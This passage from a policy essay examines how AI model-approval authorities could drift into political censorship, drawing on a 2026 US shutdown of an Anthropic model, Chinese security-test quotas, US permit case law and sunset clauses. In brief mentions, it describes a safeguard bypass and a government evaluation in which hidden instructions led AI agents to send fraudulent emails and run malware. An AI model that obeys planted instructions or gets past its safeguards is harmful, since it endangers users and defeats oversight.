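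Cato also argues that companies which avoid the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Anthropic case suggests that cooperating may not protect a company either. Anthropic says it worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but it still lost the product.

### Cyber risk or dislike of Anthropic?

Critics would have to establish more than informality and secrecy to show that the June decision was political, because a badly run safety review can still be about safety.

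The danger was real. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable had the same abilities behind its safeguards, so news that someone had bypassed them would alarm any competent official. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. The government also restrained OpenAI, which wasn't in a comparable fight with the Pentagon. According to thezvi's *AI #173*, a newsletter critical of the shutdown, the administration's complaint about Anthropic was that when officials wanted the model taken down, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why he saw no need to act.

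But the evidence that this bypass was dangerous was weak. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones could also identify them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable had also produced code demonstrating an attack, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. If a Chinese model can already do this, keeping Fable away from Chinese military intelligence achieves very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. An official could still reasonably have worried that the next bypass would expose the abilities that only Mythos had.

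The main evidence for a political motive is an earlier dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which stopped military contractors from using its models in their defence work. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "a liar" with a "god-complex".

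Anthropic sued, and Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March. She wrote that punishing the company for drawing public attention to the dispute was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to JURIST's *US District Judge blocks government ban on Anthropic AI* (2026). In August she ruled that the designation was unlawful. She observed that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which didn't fit "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

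This is the best evidence in the American case that officials used a security power for political reasons. It also shows how slowly a remedy can work. An appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a separate designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In September, after Lin ruled against it, the Pentagon still maintained that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported.

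However, Lin was judging the Pentagon's decision about whom to buy from. The Commerce Department took Fable offline three months later, after a specific report from Amazon. Hostility in one department makes hostility in another more likely but doesn't prove it. The Center for American Progress, which is harshly critical of the administration, concedes that the administration's action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same. Ball, quoted by the law firm Steptoe, couldn't tell whether it was "lawfare" against Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery".

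OpenAI received a request before its launch and Anthropic received an order after its own, but this difference is weak evidence of favouritism. OpenAI had shown the government its plans and agreed to wait. Its model also appeared less dangerous, since by OpenAI's account GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. A fair comparison would need a company on good terms with the government whose model had the same abilities and the same reported bypass as Anthropic's, and no such company existed.

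The way the dispute ended is more informative, because Anthropic trained a new safety filter before the government relented. The filter blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it. But Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, it's hard to see why the old ones justified a worldwide shutdown.

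The conditions for Fable's return were also mostly about security. Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to create teams for "shared government priorities", a phrase vague enough to cover more than security. But no published condition concerned the models' opinions, Anthropic's public criticism of the government, or its limits on military use. If officials had been using the shutdown to win the Pentagon's argument, we would expect a concession on surveillance or weapons, and we know of none.

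Lutnick's post mentioned "alignment across the US Government", by which he probably meant that the agencies now agreed. Fortune (2026) instead paraphrased him as having ensured that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, which would suggest a test of loyalty.

Fear of blame may explain the letter better than ideology or a careful estimate of the risk. Once Amazon's warning had reached the Cabinet, any official who ignored it would have been blamed for the next big cyberattack. Kessler said that letters of this kind don't need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which left few people able to object. An official who was merely frightened could have written the same letter as one who hated Anthropic, and outsiders would need the internal assessment to know which motive was behind it.

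Rasser, who wants a statutory agency to review AI security, points to another kind of influence, in which one technology company's private claims about another's model determined what the public could use. Amazon, which is Anthropic's partner as well as its competitor, may have been right to report the bypass. But if a competitor's warning can take a product off the market before anyone has publicly checked it, other companies may try the same tactic against their own competitors.

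The choice of early partners could become political even if nobody reviews a model's content. The Center for American Progress imagines the government giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model and denying it to the Democrats. It offers no evidence that this has happened. The order provides for choosing partners who will promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, and a party committee would fit those criteria poorly. With a secret list, though, outsiders would not know whether officials had followed them.

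### Socialist values in a Chinese security test

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold core socialist values and forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or split the country. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilize society must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. Because this requirement depends on a service's potential influence on the public, a powerful model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory doesn't need the assessment.

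A national committee on cybersecurity standards turned these principles into a test. Its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, published in February 2024, lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, violations of core socialist values, contains eight risks, including subversion, separatism and damage to the national image. Nine more concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical advice. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

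The company does the testing itself or hires someone to do it. These are the main requirements in the 2024 document:

| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
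| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The company tests the model's answers with questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000, including at least 50 for each of the eight political risks. At least 400 questions are therefore political, or 20% of a bank of the minimum size. If the sample has the same proportions, a model that fails all the political questions but answers everything else perfectly will score 80% and miss the pass mark. The model also has to discuss politics in an acceptable way rather than refuse, because the questions it should answer must include some about China's political system, history and heroes.

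The same document mentions AI that deceives people or copies itself, and the misuse of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. These dangers appear in a general note that companies should pay attention to them, with no quota of test questions, so the test is far stricter about separatism than about biological weapons.

The political purpose was in the rules from the start, so this isn't mission creep. Anyone designing an approval authority can still learn from it, because it shows that engineers can set sample sizes and pass marks for political criteria as easily as for any others. If a regional publisher's model argued for independence, it would receive a percentage score and fail the test, and no official would have to express an opinion.

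The Chinese inspectors in the MIRI draft would represent a government that already reviews models this way, and they might do the same for an international authority. But the domestic assessment could also make Beijing less likely to press that authority for political refusals, since it doesn't need foreign help to keep a separatist chatbot from Chinese users. Beijing would be more tempted to seek a refusal for a model that someone wanted to train abroad, because the inspectors' refusal would apply there and its domestic test doesn't.

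### Party narratives in an American evaluation

CAISI, the office that tested Fable's new safeguards, had already scored models for political content. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The 19 sets of tests covered performance, cost, security and censorship.

Most of the findings were about ordinary security. In one test, CAISI hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent had to read during a task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow the instructions, and in the simulation they sent fraudulent emails and ran malware. CAISI also made plainly malicious requests, using a common way around safeguards. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of these requests, compared with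 8% for the American models.

CAISI then asked the models politically sensitive questions and counted the answers that repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models gave such answers four times as often as the American ones. The ratio alone is little cause for alarm, because it would be the same whether the rates were 4% and 1% or 40% and 10%.

CAISI, a technical office, took up this subject on public instructions from the White House, not on its staff's own initiative. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the office to evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship".

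It's harder to say whether the test was fair. All seven models got the same questions, but the questions were about one government's falsehoods, so a model trained to repeat American official claims would have lost no points for it. The choice is defensible because a popular chatbot that repeats a foreign government's propaganda could be a security problem, and most people would want to know if a chatbot gave them false information about a massacre. But neither problem is a catastrophic risk, so an authority limited to such risks would have no reason to run the test.

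CAISI reported the political score separately from the security scores, so someone who cares only about hijacked agents can ignore it. CAISI also had no power to approve or refuse DeepSeek's models, which anyone could already download. If an approval authority combined the political and security scores, it could reject a secure model because of a poor political score.

On the day the Action Plan appeared, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and it gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma that a model shouldn't favour. The order applies to federal purchases and states that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. A company that ignores it loses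 federal customers but may still sell to everyone else.

A government may be selective about what it buys, so setting a standard for its purchases differs from the political review an approval authority might carry out. The worry is that officials could apply the same standard when deciding whether to allow a release. The Center for American Progress finds it easy to imagine the administration secretly demanding changes to a model's content before allowing a launch. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported such a demand, and their published accounts of June and July cover only cybersecurity and access. But both companies still need the government's goodwill, so their silence is weak evidence that officials made no such demand.

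## How can approval criteria be written to exclude political judgement?

Drafters can make it much harder for officials to act on political motives, though no wording can remove the motives themselves. They can list the only permitted reasons for refusing a workload, require the authority to prove that one applies, and set a deadline for doing so. Without such rules, applicants have to rely on officials' restraint. In 2024 Dario Amodei urged California to "resist the temptation to commandeer" SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law, for unrelated goals, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). The governor vetoed the bill, so nobody tested this request, but officials could have ignored it without breaking any rule.

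### Limiting the reasons for refusal

A closed list of grounds stops officials from adding new reasons as their interests change, but only if the text makes clear that the list is closed. The MIRI draft doesn't make this clear. The terms on the list also need definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a proposed federal framework for relying on "severe risk" without defining it. It pointed out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, nobody had settled which incidents were "critical".

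The list of grounds should name causes as well as harms. An official can connect almost any model to a ground like "nuclear attack" through a long enough chain of events. Narrowing the ground to technical help with making or using a nuclear weapon rules out that argument. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in roughly this way.

An exclusion clause is useful even when a closed list of dangers already rules out other grounds, because officials can present a political objection as evidence of a listed danger or add it to a weak safety case to win support. A clause that excludes opinions, sponsors and economic effects by name gives the applicant a specific rule to cite. It must still let reviewers look for virus genomes, so it should restrict only how they use what they read. The criteria also shouldn't include a test that weighs benefits, because reviewers could use it to reject work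 on political grounds. University ethics boards weren't supposed to consider a study's effects on public policy, but they could still call its findings unimportant.

A numerical threshold for harm excludes problems such as loneliness or the loss of translators' jobs, and makes any lowering of the threshold visible. Drafters also have to decide how likely the harm must be, which is harder. Suppose the charter allows a refusal only when there is more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10,000 people or more. The authority could stop a project with a 1 in 500 chance of killing 10,000 people, or 20 deaths on average, but would have to approve one with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people, or 8,000 deaths on average.

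Using expected deaths as the threshold fixes this but creates a worse problem, because an official could refuse any project by citing a risk that nobody can disprove. If the limit were 10 deaths, a claimed 1 in 800 million chance of human extinction would be enough. Drafters would do better to base the grounds for refusal on something reviewers can test, such as whether the model can guide a non-expert through making a pathogen. The list of grounds would then be only as good as the tests, but an applicant can challenge a test result much more easily than a guess about extinction.

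### Films, newspaper racks and park rallies

American constitutional law has well-developed rules for permits, because officials who can refuse a permit are tempted to punish speech they dislike. Three Supreme Court cases are especially useful to someone drafting an AI charter.

Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). It held that a censor must either grant a licence or go to court within a short, fixed time. In court, the censor must prove that the law doesn't protect the film, and the court must decide promptly. Under Maryland's system the exhibitor had to sue, and many would find it cheaper not to show the film.

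Putting the burden of proof on the authority counteracts officials' fear of blame, because "we couldn't rule it out" is no longer enough for a refusal. But a mistake can do much more harm with AI than with films. When nobody can establish whether a model is dangerous, the authority would lose under a strict version of Freedman's rule, so most uncertain cases would be approved. A reasonable compromise is to split the burden. The applicant must first supply the evidence that only it has, such as test results and security plans, and the authority must then prove its case from that evidence.

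Deadlines limit how much a government can demand in exchange for an approval, and how long an inspector can hint that the eyewitness accounts are a problem. The simplest deadline is automatic approval after, say, 30 days. The Institute for Security and Technology found a weakness in this approach when it criticized a framework that let developers release a model if the government's evaluator ran late. The safeguard would be only as strong as the evaluator's capacity, so a government that wanted weak controls could get them by cutting the evaluator's budget. *Freedman* suggests a better default, in which a missed deadline sends the case to a judge. For small workloads, automatic approval is probably safe enough.

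*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988) shows why requiring written reasons isn't enough. An Ohio city let its mayor decide who could put newspaper racks on public property. The mayor had to explain any refusal, and could attach any terms the mayor thought necessary and reasonable to a permit. The US Supreme Court struck this down by four votes to three. The law didn't limit which reasons counted, so the mayor could refuse a rack by writing that it was not in the public interest. The newspaper could sue without first applying for a permit, because the judges recognized that a newspaper might soften its coverage to please the mayor and so never receive a refusal it could challenge.

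The MIRI draft gives its inspectors even more freedom than Lakewood gave its mayor, because they don't have to give reasons. Reasons become useful when officials must tie them to a listed ground and can't replace them later. Under that rule, an inspector who objected first to the archive and then to the business plan would have to defend the first objection or approve the run.

In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), campaigners for legal marijuana challenged a rule requiring a permit for gatherings of more than 50 people in a park. The US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the rule. It listed 13 grounds for refusal, none of them about the message. Officials had 14 days to answer, extendable to 28, and had to explain a refusal in writing. Because the rule didn't concern content, the city didn't have to go to court to justify each refusal, as a film censor would. The rule still needed standards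 clear enough for a judge to check decisions against them.

Chicago also processed applications in order of receipt, so officials could assign a popular Saturday afternoon without comparing the merits of a marijuana rally and a church picnic. An AI charter could likewise separate the safety decision from any ranking of projects. Safety staff would decide each case without seeing the queue for chips, and a different body would distribute the chips by lottery, auction or order of arrival. Governments that insisted on choosing by merit would at least have to do so openly, rather than disguise the choice as a safety finding.

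The campaigners objected that officials could still overlook a defect in a favourite's application, because the rule said only that they "may" refuse on the listed grounds. The Court answered that judges could deal with favouritism if a pattern appeared. Anyone in Chicago could see who was holding rallies, but outsiders would see a pattern in AI approvals only if the authority published them. An AI charter should therefore require publication, and should say that officials "shall" refuse, instead of "may".

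### Would a licence for AI models survive in an American court?

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, applied these precedents to a law requiring government approval to train or release a model. They expect such a law to survive a legal challenge if it sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions, gives applicants access to a court, and makes the government justify a refusal. Scher is also the lead author of the MIRI draft, whose procedure for approving workloads has none of these safeguards.

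Mark and Scher's answer depends partly on what counts as speech. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which nobody reads as an expression of ideas. It also probably protects text that people use a model to produce, so a safety test that examines this text might count as regulating content. The government would then have to show that the test served a compelling interest and was narrowly tailored to it. Mark and Scher think the government could show this for a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. They compare such help to conduct, and contrast it with the refusal of DeepSeek's R1 model to criticize the Chinese Communist Party. A permit that depended on the publisher removing testimony about a massacre would almost certainly fail this standard.

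No list of approval grounds can rule out political side effects, because developers don't fully understand how training changes a model, and safety training can worsen some political biases. An authority could therefore require a neutral safety measure and still unintentionally change the political opinions a model expresses.

American administrative law adds two protections. A court can strike down an agency's rule if the agency relied on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider, which makes an exclusion clause easier to enforce. Since 2024, judges have also interpreted ambiguous laws themselves instead of deferring to the agency, whereas the World Bank's directors interpret their own charter.

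None of these rules would bind a treaty body directly. The First Amendment restrains American governments, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad can't claim its protection. The publisher in the border province probably couldn't use it even against the American inspector, and an American company would have no First Amendment claim against the Chinese inspector. Drafters who want these rules would have to write them into the treaty and create a tribunal to apply them.

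### Three American bills

Congress is considering when the US government may block a model. The three proposals below concern national powers over a few advanced developers, but they show how differently drafters can assign the burden of proof.

| Proposal | Ground for blocking a model | Who decides, and who must prove it | Other government powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | The government judges the model unsafe | The government decides and the company may sue, with the burden not yet public | Not yet public |
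| FRONTIER Act | Imminent risk of a defined catastrophe | The Commerce Secretary decides and must support the order at a hearing | Barred only for action on the same ground |
| Anthropic draft | Imminent risk above similar harm thresholds | A federal court decides after the Commerce Department makes its case | National security powers and export controls remain |

The Senate draft had no published text in September, when Stan (2026) relayed Reuters' account of it in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have. According to Semafor, one of them, Ted Cruz, described the draft's subject as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". That list would be fairly tight if the bill used it to define "unsafe", but Cruz's description isn't binding.

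The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, contains most of the devices discussed above. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53's, including the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. To block a model, the Commerce Secretary must find that such a risk is present or impending. A final order must state the facts and reasons in writing. Every order must describe the dangerous circumstances, the conditions for lifting the order, and any correction that would remove the danger. Orders expire after fixed periods.

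The Secretary can issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, before completing this finding. The company may request a hearing, where the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the Secretary chooses the hearing officer. Courts can't review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, unless the company argues that the Act is unconstitutional. The shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so an identical shutdown could begin and end under the FRONTIER Act without a judge examining the evidence. Anthropic would at least have received a description of the danger, which it says Howard Lutnick's letter lacked.

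The Act also tries to stop officials from using other powers to reach the same result. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls the emergency procedure the exclusive means of restricting a model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds". This is much better than the disclaimer in Executive Order 14409, because it limits powers under other laws and lets the company sue. But it applies only when officials act on that ground, so it does less to restrain officials who give another reason. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, and a future Secretary could argue that this is an espionage concern outside the Act.

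Two definitions in the Act could cause trouble in a charter. The first requires private evaluators to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, meaning that they ensure a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator who thinks election leaflets are worthless would count a smaller benefit and could demand stronger safeguards. The Act doesn't use this test for emergency orders, which carry the power to block. The second definition uses computing and spending thresholds to decide who is covered. Officials may raise these thresholds but not lower them, so they can't extend the rules to smaller developers. But as algorithms improve, dangerous models will need less computation, and only Congress could bring them under the rules.

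Under Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, a court makes the decision from the start. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the draft uses the same thresholds. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. This procedure comes close to *Freedman*, and a politically motivated Secretary would find it very hard to use.

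The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This imbalance would also favour powerful sponsors, because shutting down a model with 100 million users does far more economic damage than blocking a small publisher's model, even if both are equally dangerous.

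In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who defended the draft by arguing that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse". Mowshowitz replies that some AI disasters can't be undone, so the government must be able to take a model down first and argue later. He notes that it can already do so in practice, and would prefer a formal procedure that companies could quickly challenge. Cimino also said the draft wouldn't replace export controls. If so, Anthropic, which lost its product to an export-control letter, could lose it the same way again even if the bill passed. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to revise at least part of the draft.

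Mowshowitz is right about emergencies, but his argument only justifies a short halt. After that, a court can decide without deference while the model stays offline. A quick order, as in the FRONTIER Act, followed within two or three weeks by a ruling from an independent judge, as in the Anthropic draft, would protect both safety and applicants better than either bill does. An authority that approves workloads before training has even less need for speed, because the run hasn't started and waiting a few weeks for a tribunal puts nobody at risk.

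### A model clause

An AI charter could combine these devices as follows. The numbers are only illustrations.

> The Authority must refuse a workload if it shows, by tests or other evidence specific to that workload, that the model could kill more than 10,000 people by (a) giving technical help to make or use a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, (b) carrying out or giving technical help with a cyberattack, or (c) acting outside human control. It must approve every other workload for which the applicant has supplied the evidence listed in Annex A. It must not refuse, delay or attach conditions to a workload because of its subject, opinions, customers, sponsor or economic effects. It may consider these only as evidence of a danger listed in (a) to (c), and must not accept an offer to change them for any other reason. No member may use any other power to get around these prohibitions.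 Within 30 days of receiving the evidence, the Authority must approve the workload or publish a refusal that names the danger and explains how this workload would cause it. If it does neither, or if the applicant appeals, an independent tribunal must decide within 14 days, without deference to the Authority.

Suppose an official who wants to stop the publisher's model first refuses approval on the grounds that the model will inflame separatists, who will seize an army base and the nuclear weapons stored there. This fails under paragraph 1, because the model gives no technical help with a weapon. The official would need a test showing that it does, and a language model trained on a regional archive with 10²³ FLOP is unlikely to produce that result.

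The official then decides that the application is incomplete. Annex A requires a description of the training data, and the official wants the origin of every eyewitness account before the 30 days begin. The clause allows this because paragraph 3 starts the clock only when the Authority has received the evidence. It would help to add that the Authority has five days to identify anything missing from Annex A, may do so only once, and must start the clock when the applicant supplies it. The annex must also be specific, or the official will find something missing from every application.

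In a third attempt, the publisher's own government cuts the data centre's electricity and says the grid is overloaded. Paragraph 4 forbids this if the real reason is the model's politics, but the government will deny that. Banning every action that might stop a workload would go too far, because governments have to enforce fire codes and collect taxes. So the tribunal would have to find out whether the national broadcaster's data centre had kept its power. Better drafting can't remove the need for that investigation, and a government may well ignore the ruling.

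The clause would also require the authority to approve some projects that many people would want to stop, such as a model that persuades voters extremely well or the ministry's censorship tool, because neither is on the list. Governments that think mass persuasion could be catastrophic should argue for adding it, with a definition that reviewers can apply to their allies as well as their opponents.

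### When the list goes out of date

The main objection to a closed list is that AI changes faster than treaties. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and doesn't list AI that speeds up the development of more powerful AI. By June 2026 Anthropic had made this one of the four catastrophic risks in its proposed framework for Congress, according to Quartz (2026). After nine months, an authority bound by SB 53's list would have had no criterion for a danger that a leading developer considered serious. Hashim criticizes Anthropic's draft as similarly rigid because it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for what counts as safe. The Foundation for American Innovation praises the FRONTIER Act for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute, so that they can change as AI does.

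Methods of detecting harms go out of date faster than the list of harms itself. Tests, pathogen lists and lists of suspicious training techniques may need updating every few months, and the authority's staff can do that without adding a new reason for refusal. Harms such as mass death will still be grounds for concern in ten years. The charter should therefore fix the harms and their causes, and leave the detection methods to an annex that staff can change. Someone has to check that each new test measures a listed danger, because staff could otherwise add a test for "social stability" as a technical update.

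New causes do appear, however, and a body other than the reviewers should add them. The reviewers could propose an addition, but a conference of all the member governments would publish the proposal, take comments and vote. LawAI, a legal research institute, similarly recommends periodic reviews, a statement of the law's purpose to guide changes, and a designated updater with enough expertise. Governments could still add a political ground this way, but only in public, and officials who wanted to use it against a particular applicant couldn't add it by themselves.

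A public process takes time. Mark and Scher describe the usual American procedure for a major regulation. The White House may review the proposal for up to 90 days, the public has 30 to 180 days to comment, and the White House may then review the final version for up to another 90. With full-length reviews, that takes 210 to 360 days, not counting the time to write the rule. By then, at the rate of algorithmic progress cited in the MIRI draft, a developer could get the same capability with about a half to a third of the computation. A conference of governments might be slower, and a country whose companies led in a dangerous new method could try to block its addition. A two-thirds vote without vetoes would make blocking harder, but the United States and China might refuse to join on those terms.

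The authority therefore needs some power to act on a danger that isn't yet listed. It could put a workload on hold for 45 days if it published a description of the danger, showed that more than 10,000 people could die, and asked the conference to add the new cause. If the conference didn't agree in time, the hold would end, and the authority couldn't repeat it on the same facts. The FRONTIER Act has a similar ban on repeating provisional orders. A hostile official could still use this power to delay the publisher for longer than the 18 days its run needs. But the official would have to make up a new danger on that scale, defend it before every member government, and explain how it was connected to a regional archive.

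## Do sunset clauses stop a mandate from growing?

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it. A 45-day hold that ends unless governments confirm it is a small example. Sunset clauses appeal to people who worry about mission creep because officials must regularly persuade somebody that they still need the power. But legislators have used renewals to widen mandates as well as to narrow them. One American programme against chemical terrorism ended even though the House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to keep it. In an AI treaty run by two rival governments, the government that cared less about the treaty could also demand concessions in return for agreeing to a renewal.

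### What expires, and when

Drafters can put an expiry date on the whole authority, on one of its powers or on each new rule. If the whole authority expires, neither the publisher in the border province nor a company trying to build superintelligence needs a permit any longer. If only the power to cap chip production expires, approvals continue as before. Expiry dates on each new rule are more selective still. For example, officials who removed a training technique from the approved list would have to justify the removal again after two years or let people use the technique.

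Expiring rules are the best fit for mission creep because creep happens without an open decision, and renewing a rule requires one. If staff guidance lapsed every two years unless the authority republished it, an official who had started to treat "threatens stability" as a catastrophic risk would have to publish that wording and defend it. Expiry wouldn't affect unwritten habits, such as hinting to applicants that they should drop the eyewitness accounts.

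Expiry can depend on a condition instead of a date. A date is easy to apply, but the danger may be worse when the power ends than when it began. A condition, such as proof that developers can control a superintelligence, ties the power to the danger, but someone has to decide when developers have met it. The authority is a poor choice because its staff would be deciding whether to abolish their own jobs.

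### Who gains when two governments must agree

Either government can end a treaty that lapses unless both renew it, and either can preserve a treaty that continues unless both agree to stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the treaty is worth 10 units to the United States and 2 to China. If it continues by default, China gets its 2 units and has little to bargain with, but if it lapses by default, China can threaten not to renew, even though it also wants the treaty. If they then split the combined 12 units evenly, the United States has to give China something worth 4.

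Now suppose the treaty costs China 3 units. If the default is lapse, the United States can still buy a renewal. Splitting the 7-unit surplus evenly, it would pay China 6.5 units, which is China's cost of 3 plus half the surplus. If the default is continuation, the treaty stays in place because China would offer at most 3 units to end it and the United States would want at least 10. The treaty survives in both cases, and the default only determines whether the United States pays China. Real governments also bluff and misjudge each other, so a sunset adds some risk that a treaty both want will end by accident.

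A government could demand a wider mandate in exchange for renewal. Beijing might renew only if incitement to separatism became a ground for refusing a workload, and Washington might accept because it wanted the training limits to continue. The sunset clause, which was meant to restrain the reviewers, would then leave the publisher worse off.

American senators already use renewals to bargain for new provisions. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul insists that any long-term renewal of a 2015 law on sharing cyberattack information include a provision on speech. Whether or not the provision is a good one, he can demand it only because the law needs renewing.

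### A treaty that became permanent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 with a mild sunset clause. Article X called for a conference after 25 years to decide, by a majority of members, whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for a further fixed period or periods (quoted in United Nations, 1995). The conference could not choose to end the treaty immediately, and no government had a veto.

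The deadline gave some governments leverage anyway. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* explains that members wanted consensus on such an important decision, although a majority would have been enough. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reports that the Arab states, led by Egypt, would agree only in return for commitments to bring more countries into the treaty and to address Israel's nuclear weapons programme. They got a resolution on the subject, and on 11 May 1995 the conference made the treaty permanent without a vote.

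NPT members kept their review conferences but could no longer threaten to withhold an extension. The 2026 review ended in deadlock over Iran, and Goodman (2026) points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that single regional issues had also deadlocked the 2015 and 2022 reviews. The treaty remained in force each time, which is reassuring for anyone who fears the spread of nuclear weapons but discouraging for a government that was counting on a review to change something.

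The NPT is weak evidence on mission creep because the 1995 decision changed the treaty's duration but not its main obligations. It does show that governments use an expiry date to get things they couldn't at an ordinary meeting.

### Temporary surveillance since 2007

In August 2007 the US Congress passed a law, due to expire after 180 days, that let the government monitor foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. It expired the following February. In July 2008 Congress replaced it with section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which also had an expiry date. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), Congress set a new expiry date each time it renewed the law, and generally changed the law at the same time.

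The 2024 renewal widened section 702 in two ways. Congress added information on the international drug trade to what agencies may collect. It also let the government demand help from almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions such as homes and restaurants. Goitein (2026), in testimony critical of the programme, said the second change covered a "dizzying range" of companies and organizations.

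The same law also narrowed the power by banning the collection of messages that merely mention a target and tightening supervision of searches involving politicians, journalists and religious groups. The FBI's count of its searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article from the anoni.net community. Goitein warns that the FBI hasn't tracked all its searches, so the real numbers may be much higher.

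Congress openly decided to widen the power, so this wasn't mission creep. But the sunset didn't keep the power small. It gave the intelligence agencies' supporters and critics a regular occasion to bargain, and both got something.

Section 702 lapsed for the first time on 12 June 2026. A vote to renew it had failed in the House during a separate fight over who should lead the intelligence agencies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*). The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

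The surveillance continued because a court had reportedly approved it in March for a year, and the law lets existing approvals run to their end. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that this approval will end on 17 March 2027. By 18 November lawmakers still hadn't settled whether to restore section 702 through the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil society groups opposed that route because it would avoid a proper debate.

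This transition rule prevents a sudden gap, which an AI treaty would also need to avoid. But it probably made the June deadline easier to miss, since nothing stopped that day. Officials may also look for another source of the same power. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes a letter in which two Senate committee chairmen urged the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. Similarly, an AI authority whose power to refuse a project had expired might ask a member government to use its export controls.

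### Two laws that Congress let die

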